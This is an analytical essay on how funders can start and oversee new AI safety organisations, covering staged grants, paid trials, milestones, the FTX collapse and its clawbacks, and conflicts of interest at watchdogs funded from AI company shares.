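BlueDot Impact, which mainly runs courses, has held at least three Incubator Weeks. Lysander Mawby attended the first, helped run the next two and is now building a safety company. BlueDot also counts at least four startups that came out of its course on AI strategy.

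Counting organisations is a poor way to compare these programmes. GovAI names two organisations that alumni of its earlier programmes launched, the Safe AI Forum and Trajectory Labs. The Safe AI Forum arranges international dialogues on AI safety, which no investor would pay for. Trajectory Labs builds safety evaluations and training environments for the large AI developers, which is close to the business that Oliver Habryka predicted young safety founders would drift into. Its evaluations may be valuable, but a funder should know how much of its work is evaluation before counting it as a success for safety.

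A very recent programme suggests that a determined search can quickly find people who say they want to found a safety organisation. keesbrinkmans (2026), in *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, describes organising a two-week "cofounding sprint" in San Francisco about a week after getting the money for it. In the first two days the organisers got five sign-ups, three of them spam. A few days later they had filled 30 places and were turning people away. They had expected demand and were surprised that recruiting and vetting were the hardest part. They call all 30 people top quality, but they had only days to judge, so it is unclear whether the 30 would be good founders.

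### Starting from the gap

In active grantmaking, Muehlhauser's team first works out what a missing project should do, then recruits a founder and adapts the project to that person's strengths and views. Junior staff can do some of this work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a fellowship whose fellows may write up how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is, interview outside experts, and pitch the idea to potential founders.

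Suppose a grantmaker suspects that the field needs another independent auditor. The grantmaker starts the write-up with what existing evaluators leave undone. METR and Apollo already test for deception and loss of control, so the gap might be tests of whether a model helps novices make weapons. The grantmaker then asks people at both organisations whether a new team could get access to unreleased models. If not, more money won't help, and the grantmaker should stop there or switch to models that anyone can download. If so, the grantmaker asks the same people who could lead the work. Three of them name the engineer. She agrees that the gap exists but thinks the tests should cover AI agents as well as chatbots, so the grantmaker changes the plan to suit her.

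Posting an idea on a public list takes the funder less time per founder than a search like this, but it attracts only people who read such lists. A personal approach can reach someone who has never thought of founding anything.

The longest record of a similar method comes from outside AI safety. Charity Entrepreneurship, now called Ambitious Impact (AIM), has run a programme since 2018 that starts charities, mainly in global health and animal welfare. Its researchers choose the ideas before it recruits people. It then trains the recruits for about two months, during which they try working with different partners, and helps the resulting pairs raise a first grant, usually no more than about $200,000. By 2025 it had started roughly 50 charities. One of them, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, began in 2020 by testing paint in Malawi for lead. The government agreed to enforce its lead limits,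 and the charity now works in more than 20 countries.

AIM estimates that about two in five of its charities become as cost-effective as the best in their fields, two in five survive but stay small or unproven, and one in five close early. This is a very good record for new organisations, but AIM was assessing its own work and had no comparison group. Some of the founders would have started good charities without AIM, and donors who admire the programme may keep weaker charities alive.

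AIM's record applies only partly to AI safety. AIM can choose ideas that have already been tested in trials, such as vaccination reminders, and estimate the cost of each death or illness prevented, but an auditor of AI models can't count the catastrophes it prevented. AIM's record is better evidence that strangers can learn to run a charity someone else thought of than that a funder can tell which AI safety projects are worth starting. The first point still matters, because a common objection to active grantmaking is that founders work hard only on their own ideas.

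### A short paid trial

Interviews and references can show a funder whether a person is able and honest, but much less about how that person behaves when a plan fails. Few applicants have founded a safety organisation before, so there is rarely a track record to check. A short paid trial lets the funder see the applicant at work. The engineer might take $60,000 for four months, run one audit on an already public model, and hire one part-time colleague.

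She should also use the time to look for reasons not to start. Coefficient Giving advises founders to talk to people who may already be working on the problem, and says an early exploration grant is a good way to pay for this. If a founder finds that an existing organisation has the staff and relationships she would need years to build, Coefficient Giving invites her to pitch a new team inside it. This partly answers Habryka's objection that people who want the field to grow can join a large employer.

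The trial saves money but loses some good founders. Suppose 100 people apply and 30 of them would build a good organisation with $1 million, but the funder can't tell which 30. A $60,000 trial of each applicant gives the right answer four times out of five, so 24 of the 30 pass, along with 14 of the other 70.

| | Total cost | Organisations started | Good ones | Cost per good one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
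| $1 million for everyone | $100 million | 100 | 30 | $3.3 million |
| Trial first, then $1 million for those who pass | $44 million | 38 | 24 | $1.8 million |

The trial is clearly better than funding everyone when money is scarce, but the choice is closer when money is plentiful and founders are scarce. Funding everyone costs $56 million more and yields six more good organisations, at about $9.3 million each. Coefficient Giving has paid more than that for a promising start. The stronger argument for the trial is that it leaves 14 weak organisations instead of 70. Each weak organisation employs people who could be useful elsewhere and will ask a busy grantmaker to renew its grant.

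A funder with spare money should therefore make trials generous and easy to get, and pay attention to the six people whom the test wrongly turned away. A second trial on a different idea would cost another $60,000 per person, which is a small amount if founders are the scarce input.

Some people can't take four months away from a job, or would lose a visa by leaving it. GovAI's salaried year suits them better because it gives them an employer while they explore.

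### What staging buys

Tailwind's grant sizes let a funder start many projects cheaply and add money only where the work goes well. Suppose a funder makes 20 pre-seed grants of $1 million, then gives $10 million each to the best five, and finally gives $100 million to the best of those:

(20 × $1 million) + (5 × $10 million) + (1 × $100 million) = $170 million

The same money would pay for 17 grants of $10 million with no later stages, so staging adds only three more attempts. It mainly changes where the money goes. In the staged portfolio, the 15 projects that stop early receive $15 million in total, the four that stop after a seed grant receive $44 million in total, and the winner receives $111 million.

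The advantage of funding projects in stages depends on what the funder learns between stages. Suppose that of every 20 projects, one is outstanding and produces 5 units of value per $1 million, four are decent and produce 1 unit, and the other 15 produce nothing. Nobody can tell them apart at the start.

| How the funder spends $170 million | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 17 unstaged grants of $10 million | 76.5 |
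| Staged, but choosing by lot at each stage | 76.5 |
| Staged, choosing correctly, but the last $100 million achieves nothing | 99 |
| Staged, choosing correctly, and the last $100 million works as well as the first | 599 |

The average project produces 0.45 units per $1 million, so a funder who learns nothing gets 170 × 0.45 = 76.5 units however it divides the money. Choosing correctly helps even if the largest grant produces nothing. The figure of 599 is far too high, because few organisations can spend their hundredth million as well as their first, and no funder always chooses correctly. But most of the possible gain comes from one large grant to the right organisation, so a funder who makes grants in stages and then doesn't make the last one gives up most of the benefit.

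MATS, one of the field's main training programmes, grew out of a side project by some students connected with a Stanford group on existential risks. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave the project $250,000 in 2019. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) recounts this history and says that many of the organisation's most important grantees didn't look important at first. We hear about MATS because it worked, so its history is little evidence of how often a small grant grows into something large. But it does show that a funder could back MATS with $250,000 at a time when nobody would have offered $10 million.

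Staging takes time, and time may be short. A founder who used the full period of a pre-seed grant and then a seed grant would wait 27 to 54 months for the largest sum. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, so it lets founders apply for the next stage whenever they are ready, perhaps three months into a pre-seed grant. This shortens the wait, but three months is very little time to learn anything. If early promotion became normal, the staged portfolio would start to look like the 17 unstaged grants.

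Staging also takes more decisions, 26 compared with 17 for the unstaged portfolio. If every decision took 100 hours of a grantmaker's time, staging would take 900 more hours. If the small grants instead took 40 hours each, the seed grants 100 each and the scale grant 300, the staged portfolio would take 1,600 hours, compared with 1,700 for the unstaged one at 100 hours per decision. A funder short of grantmakers can therefore stage its grants only if it spends less time on the small ones.

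Sometimes a funder already knows enough about a founder to skip the early stages. Coefficient Giving recently approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who has worked in the field for many years. A pre-seed year would have added little to what Irving's published work already showed about his research ability, though it might have shown more about whether he can run an organisation of that size. A funder that skips the early stages can still pay the grant in yearly instalments, as long as the founder can make long-term offers to staff.

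### Milestones that are not revenue

A company seeking its next funding round can point to sales as evidence of progress, but the founder of a safety nonprofit has no measure that simple. Coefficient Giving warns that even a company's revenue may not track the impact that matters. The funder and the founder therefore have to agree on other evidence, preferably before the money arrives.

The easiest things to count, such as reports, staff and conference talks, are usually the least useful because they increase with spending whether or not the work is good. Better milestones depend on someone outside the organisation, or on a test the founder could fail.

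| Project | Weak milestone | Better milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing group | Publishes six audits | Finds a dangerous ability that another team has deliberately hidden in a model |
| Incident database | Records 1,000 incidents | A regulator or developer changes a rule because of a recorded incident |
| Treaty verification | Builds a prototype | Engineers paid to cheat the device fail to do so |
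| Scorecard of AI companies | Gets press coverage | Two experts who score a company separately give it nearly the same marks |

Much of this is still open to BlueDot's criticism that donor-funded researchers can carry on for years without proving their value to anyone who would use the work. The hidden-ability test and the attempt to cheat the device avoid that problem, because researchers can't pass them by being persuasive. The regulator's decision is weaker evidence, since the regulator might have changed the rule anyway. Where no test of either kind is possible, as in much basic alignment research, the funder must again rely on expert opinion.

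Economists of science have measured a drawback of strict milestones. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. During the period studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed scientists for five years, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, paid for specified projects over shorter periods, and scientists whose projects failed might struggle to get another grant.

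The economists compared 73 scientists whom the Hughes institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but didn't hold a Hughes appointment. Because Hughes selects people who are already doing well, the economists gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier careers most resembled those of the Hughes scientists. They measured how each group's output changed after the appointments.

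The comparison implied that the Hughes scientists published 39 per cent more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96 per cent more papers that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent. They also produced 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that the scientists were taking bigger risks, and the keywords of their papers showed that they were moving into new subjects.

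The study wasn't a randomised trial, and the Hughes committee may have noticed promise that publication records don't show. The appointment also brings money and prestige as well as patience, so patience may explain only part of the result. The scientists already had strong records, so the study doesn't support giving five years of freedom to a first-time founder whom nobody has seen at work.

It does support changing the kind of review as a founder moves up the stages. At pre-seed, the funder is mostly learning about the person, so short grant periods make sense. Once the engineer has shown that she can run good audits and admit bad ones, a three-year seed grant with few fixed deliverables may get more from her than three one-year grants. Tailwind's seed grants run for up to 36 months, which would allow this.

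A founder will also take more risks if an honest failure doesn't end her funding. Suppose the engineer spends six months finding out that no developer will let her test unreleased models. She has missed her milestone but learned something the funder needed to know, and if she comes back with a good plan for auditing downloadable models, her first grant was money well spent. Coefficient Giving seems to expect some failures, since its example of a founder ready for seed funding is someone who has tested a few ideas and got traction with one.

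### The next stage, or the end

At each decision the funder can give more money, extend the trial or stop. Extending can keep a capable founder on a failing project for another year, but it is tempting because it avoids an unpleasant conversation and costs little when money is plentiful. The funder should extend a trial only if the extra months will answer a specific question. For example, if the engineer needs three more months because a developer has agreed to give her access in March, the funder will know in March whether she got it.

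Someone other than the original grantmaker should review a project before it receives a large second grant. Each project on Tailwind's list already has a grantmaker who wants it to exist. That enthusiasm helps at the start but becomes a problem if the evidence later counts against the project. At Coefficient Giving, the second person who approves a typical grant could do this review if they had time to read more than the grantmaker's summary.

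A founder may also leave because investors want to pay for the next stage, as many of the most promising companies did in Sabrina Howell's study of energy grants. A safety funder can count this as a good result if the investors are paying for the work the funder cared about.

Ending a grant is easier when everyone knows the terms in advance. The funder can set a date and a result that would end the grant, and reserve enough money to support staff while they find other jobs. During the period covered by the Azoulay study, the Hughes institute gave scientists about two years of reduced support when it didn't renew their appointments. For a five-person team, three months' pay might be enough.

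Some founders decide on their own to shut down. Maternal Health Initiative, a charity AIM started, trained health workers in Ghana to advise women who had recently given birth about contraception. After running pilots and reviewing the research again, its founders concluded that the programme would do less good than they had believed. They closed the charity in 2024 and published their reasons. They could have carried on, since the programme was doing some good and donors had supported it.

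Publishing the reasons a project failed helps other funders avoid the same mistake, and funders could do this as well as founders. A commenter on Muehlhauser's May post thought Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight, and that the remedy was to reflect publicly on what had gone wrong. Few founders would object to a funder publishing what it had learned from a failed grant, as long as it didn't treat them as the failure. Almost nobody else in the field has the experience of a person who has started an organisation, tested it fairly and closed it well. If founders are the scarce resource, that person should be near the top of the funder's list for the next project.

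## How direct funding goes wrong, and the signs

### Pleasing the funder

Because a donor-funded organisation can last as long as its donor likes it, its leaders have good reason to learn what the donor likes. Suppose the engineer has 100 spare hours before her grant renewal. She could spend them asking regulators what they need from an audit or polishing her application. If polishing the application does more for her chances, the organisations that survive will tend to be those that put their time into applications.

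The founder of Coordinal Research thought it was meaningless to estimate how far a project would reduce the risk of extinction, and he refused to invent the numbers for grantmakers. After closing the project, he decided he probably should have invented them, though this wouldn't have helped anyone using his software. He also regretted that he had shown the software to almost nobody. A friend who tried it in February 2026 couldn't work out the interface. Coordinal was a company and had raised $125,000 on a SAFE, so selling shares doesn't by itself bring a founder closer to users. Carol N and Chen concede that a company without revenue relies on the trust of investors instead of grantmakers.

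Policy research may be a larger example. One advocate complained that the field already had a dozen good proposals and almost nobody to draft them into bills. The advocate isn't a neutral witness, having failed to win over the main safety donors, but it is easier for a grantmaker to judge a paper than to see influence on a legislator. A funder should worry if an organisation can't name anyone who would miss its work.

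Funders can also ask users what helped them, as Open Philanthropy did in 2020 when it surveyed people whose work it valued. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, gives the results in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR, which runs reasoning workshops. But Open Philanthropy gave more weight to people whose work it expected to do more good, so its own tastes influenced the result. Charging users is a blunter test. Lightcone rents out a conference venue, which earned $1.8 million in 2024 when Habryka had expected $1 million.

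When work has no users yet, an expert funder may be the best judge available. But a funder's refusal can mislead as much as its approval. Habryka says most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff thought LessWrong was well worth funding, but that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone.

### Funder chicken

Austin Chen describes "funder chicken", in which two funders each hope the other will pay, like two drivers heading towards each other who each hope the other will swerve.

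Suppose two funders both value a project at 10 units, and a grant would cost either of them 4. If one funder waits three months, the project starts late and loses 1 unit of value, but the funder saves 4 units if the other one pays in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of that is above

1 ÷ 4 = 25 per cent

If both funders make this calculation, both may wait. When money is plentiful, the same grant might cost only 0.8 units. Waiting then loses more than it could save, which supports Ben Stewart's view that abundance will weaken the habit of waiting.

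But whoever pays must also investigate. If that takes staff time worth 3 units, the full cost is 3.8, and waiting is worthwhile again if the chance of rescue is above 26 per cent. Chen says grantmakers are too pressed for time to coordinate and defer to each other too much, so money alone may not end the game. A funder may also take another's silence as a sign that something is wrong with the project. If two funders both do this, they can reject a founder neither has investigated.

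If two funders praise a founder but neither gives a decision date, the founder is probably caught in this game. Either funder can end it with a backstop, such as a written promise to pay $1 million on 1 March unless somebody else has paid by then. Lightcone and the Survival and Flourishing Fund built a more elaborate remedy, the S-Process, which combines the judgements of many evaluators and funders in one round. Habryka, who helped build it and so may be biased, says it has distributed more than $100 million in five years. He guesses that it doubled the good each dollar did, and is more confident of a gain of 20 to 30 per cent.

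*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares AI safety's dominant funder to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. A second large funder would give founders another place to seek money. But each funder could then wait for the other, so backstops would matter more.

Outside donors have a legitimate reason to wait before funding a founder. Coefficient Giving says the opportunities it recommends to them are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. A donor who pays for something Good Ventures was about to fund gives up one of those better opportunities. It makes sense to ask the other funder once whether it plans to fund the project, with a deadline for the answer.

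Companies mostly avoid this problem because only investors who pay get shares, so an investor who waits may miss the deal. A donor who waits may get the same public benefit without paying.

### When a donor fails

FTX's charitable foundation launched its Future Fund in February 2022. According to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, the fund made 262 grants worth $132 million in its first four months, with about $32 million going to AI safety. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned as the company collapsed, and warned in their resignation letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Longterm Wiki estimates that about $160 million in promised grants, across all causes, were never paid.

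People had already made plans around FTX's money. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reports that a doctoral student at Cambridge dropped out when his funding never came. Lightcone, which FTX had encouraged to expand aggressively, had to cut its annual budget from $8 million to $3 million after the collapse.

When another donor's failure left grantees stranded, Open Philanthropy invited applications from those who worked in its fields and gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers. But the failure also led Open Philanthropy to pause most of its own grants for reducing risks to humanity's long-term future, apart from urgent requests and existing commitments.

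Grantees who had already received their money risked having to repay it, even if they had spent it as the donor wanted. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators reclaim some payments made in the 90 days before it filed. They can go back two years if the company moved money to keep it from its creditors.

| Recipient | What happened to the FTX money |
|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, then the parent of several effective altruism charities | It repaid $26.8 million, as much as it had received in 2022 |
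| BERI, which supports university research on existential risk | It returned everything |
| Lightcone | It returned about half and spent another 15% on legal fees |
| Anthropic | It kept the $500 million, and FTX's administrators sold the shares |

The first two figures come from Robinson (2023), in *EV updates*, and from BERI's account of its settlement. Lightcone couldn't simply return its grants, because it had spent or committed nearly all the money before FTX failed. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy for money to repay FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined. Every lawyer he interviewed advised him not to answer FTX's messages yet, which he now thinks was a mistake. FTX sued in May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

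In the same proportion as Lightcone, an organisation that had spent a $1 million grant would have to find $650,000 elsewhere. Jaan Tallinn and an associated organisation gave Lightcone $1.7 million towards its settlement. In return, Tallinn would withhold half of Lightcone's later grants until the total withheld reached $1.29 million, so future grants would cover part of the cost of the collapse.

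Anthropic fared much better. It was by far the largest of the more than 70 AI-related organisations to which FTX had given or promised money, according to *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI*. FTX had received shares in return, so its administrators recovered money by selling them to other investors instead of reclaiming it from Anthropic. A company that already has its investor's cash can therefore survive the investor's failure more easily than a charity can. But a company counting on that investor for its next funding round would be left as short of money as a grantee.

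The main American deadline for new claims against grantees passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, though other countries may allow longer. Future grantees could face similar claims, because the law must make a hard choice between charities and fraud victims. In a discussion with Habryka, one commenter pointed out that the charity at least got some use from the money, while the victims got none. If charities could always keep such gifts, a failing company would have an incentive to give its creditors' money away.

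Some people had seen warning signs. In the comments under the resignation letter, Habryka said he had told many people that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had a reputation for dishonesty. Almost everyone who shared such concerns with him seemed afraid of retaliation and asked for confidentiality. Nobody he spoke to expected fraud on that scale. Habryka accepted FTX's money anyway, partly because this left other donors more money to give elsewhere.

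The field's close ties made it harder to speak up, because few organisations could question the donor without risking their own funding or a colleague's. Fortune (2022) reported that $15 million went to Longview, which listed the Future Fund's chief executive among its advisers. However, an investigation by the law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the crimes.

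A founder should be wary of a donor whose wealth is in one volatile asset, who has no audited accounts, or who promises money much faster than they pay it. The founder can ask for the first year's money before hiring anyone, and keep six months' costs in reserve. That reserve should come from other donors, because if a donor goes bankrupt, creditors could demand the money it gave. Effective Ventures now investigates its donors more rigorously.

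Jeff Kaufman, who leads a team that watches for new pathogens, told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, administrators wouldn't claw back donations that Anthropic's employees had made from legitimately earned shares. That should reassure charities about money they have already received, but a fall in the share price could still wipe out pledges.

### When a founder does harm

A venture fund can't lose more than it puts into a company, but it may gain a hundred times as much, so it favors founders who gamble, as long as their gambles don't all fail together. A commenter on Ryan Kidd's post about founders argued that AI safety founders should be risk-averse, because their projects can do as much harm as good and the harm falls on everyone.

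Suppose a funder backs 20 founders. One does 50 units of good, 18 achieve nothing, and one does harm. A venture fund would lose only its investment in the harmful founder's company, but for a safety funder, 50 units of harm would cancel all the good the successful founder did.

The commenter also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. If ten founders consider a harmful project, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

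1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

Kidd replied that few startups could do much damage, because so many people are already working to make AI more capable that one more small company hardly changes the pace. Kidd allowed for exceptions, such as a new AI developer the size of the French company Mistral, or a toxic advocacy group. Kidd added that even if founders should be risk-averse, the field should do more to support the few capable ones who care deeply about AI safety.

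Bankman-Fried had altruistic aims, but his gambling did net harm to FTX's customers and to the movement he was funding. A commenter under the letter by Beckstead and colleagues thought Bankman-Fried had reasoned that an altruist should take big risks because the returns can't fall below zero. Venture investors had also backed FTX, so they can make the same mistake as donors, and the market may even select for founders who gamble this way.

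Kidd's reply works well for the danger of speeding up AI, where a small company adds little to what others are doing. It works less well for harm that one group can do alone. If the engineer wrongly certifies a dangerous model, or publishes weapon-making instructions that a model gave her, the damage is just as great however large the AI industry is.

A funder can let a founder take risks with the grant money but ask her to be cautious about steps she can't undo. For example, the founder might agree not to release any weapons-related result without an outside expert's approval. Starting with a small grant won't prevent irreversible harm, because publishing a dangerous file costs almost nothing. The funder should be concerned if the founder can't describe how her project might make things worse, and should ask anyone who rejected the same idea why they did.

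### Watchdogs paid from AI shares

Suppose a donor holds $1 billion of shares in an AI company and gives $5 million a year to an auditor of that company. If a critical audit lowers the share price by 1 per cent, the donor loses $10 million, twice the annual grant. The auditor knows this and may soften its findings to protect the grant, even if the donor never threatens to withdraw it.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* discusses a March 2026 essay that says funding can be biased without anyone intending it. Wealthy AI employees support groups whose outlook they share, so those groups grow, while groups that want AI companies to stop or accept binding limits get less money. Sincere donors and honest researchers don't remove the problem, according to the essay, because a watchdog must be able to criticise its donors' company even in years when the company behaves well.

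SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, illustrates the difficulty. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has lowered the company's score several times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* accepts that the ratings look rigorous but criticizes SaferAI for not publishing a conflict-of-interest policy.

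Anthropic's safety policy now calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy and now works at Anthropic, thinks the company's employees could be a major source of donations for such reviewers.

Having several donors can reduce the risk of losing funding, but only if their wealth comes from different sources. Suppose each of two donors has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to pay next year. The chance that neither can pay is 0.25 per cent if their fortunes are unrelated, but could be close to 5 per cent if both hold the same AI shares.

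Donors can also let others choose their grants, as Tallinn does because he invests in AI companies. One critic thinks the people choosing his grants may favour the industry more than they realise. Even an arm's-length fund depends on the share price if its donors contribute year by year. It would be safer for them to sell shares now and give the fund several years' cash, so that a watchdog wouldn't lose funding later if it angered them or the share price fell.

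In a small field, strict conflict-of-interest rules can disqualify many evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund bars evaluators from judging their friends' organisations. According to Habryka, this has prevented about half of them from recommending money for Lightcone and so reduced its funding.

The third answer is to publish conflicts of interest, which lets readers discount a finding but leaves the incentive in place. Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI, refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees, while Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 Transformer found no published policy on donations from frontier AI company employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI. Transformer disclosed in the same article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

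The March essay offers signs to watch for over five years. It predicts that Anthropic shares will provide more than 40 per cent of AI safety nonprofits' funding, and that groups recommending binding limits will grow more slowly than the rest. It also predicts that METR will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from government or outside the industry. METR has since secured $71 million without taking money from AI companies, which is encouraging but only one case.

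The market doesn't solve this problem, because an auditor who sells to AI developers depends on them even more directly than one funded by the developers' shareholders.

### Staff drawn from other work, and projects that should close

A new organisation can grow without the field growing. Suppose each of the engineer's five staff does 4 units of good a year, or 20 in total. Three came from ordinary software jobs and two from METR, where each did 5 units. The field's gain is

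20 − (2 × 5) = 10 units

If METR replaces them after six months with equally good people from outside the field, the first-year gain rises to 15.

The leading AI companies may have trouble replacing people too. Kidd says Anthropic struggles to find staff who share its mission, particularly for its safety teams. Project Tailwind encourages people to leave such companies, so Coefficient Giving should ask what a founder's old team will lose.

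One forum commenter recalled that FTX's money led people who had been working well-paid jobs in order to donate to quit and start AI safety organisations. A few months later FTX's money was gone, and more people were competing for the remaining funding. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds had made costly career decisions they came to regret.

A funder can reduce the damage by paying to recruit and train people from outside the field. Higher pay can also bring in newcomers. Companies compete for the same people and also offer them shares. Trying to stop staff from moving would be a mistake, because people often know where they are most useful, and an employer who keeps losing them may be using them badly.

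Grants can also keep people on a project that isn't working. Coordinal's founder came to think that small grants may do more harm than good when they keep someone trying without providing enough money to succeed. He estimated that the three jobs he was doing alone would have cost nearly $1 million a year at industry rates. If a $60,000 grant keeps someone like him on a hopeless project for six months, the work lost is worth nearly $500,000, far more than the grant.

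When a grant comes up for renewal, the funder can ask whether it would fund the same project if a stranger proposed it. The funder should be concerned if the best argument for renewal is that the staff need their jobs. Investors can also keep funding a weak company for years, but they have less reason to continue once they no longer expect a return.

Losing a major funder doesn't prove that an organisation should close. Lightcone lost its largest funder but survived 2023 with help from individuals, including $1 million each from the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. It later built the website for AI 2027. *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (Habryka, 2025) reports that at the end of 2025 Lightcone still needed about $2 million for the coming year.

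### A check after one year

Twelve months after the grant, the organisation's board can go through these questions with someone who works for neither the organisation nor the funder. For each worrying answer, the board should name a person to deal with it and set a deadline. If the answer to the last question is no, it should set a date to close the organisation.

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
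| Who used our work, and what would they have done without it? | We can't name anyone |
| What is each undecided funder waiting for? | Another funder |
| How long could we pay staff if our largest donor stopped today? | Less than six months |
| What is the worst harm we could do this year, and who could stop it? | None, or only the founder could |
| How much of our money depends on shares in companies we judge, and where do we publish this? | Most of it, or nowhere |
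| What jobs did our staff leave, and has anyone filled them? | We haven't asked |
| Knowing what we know now, would we start this organisation today? | No |
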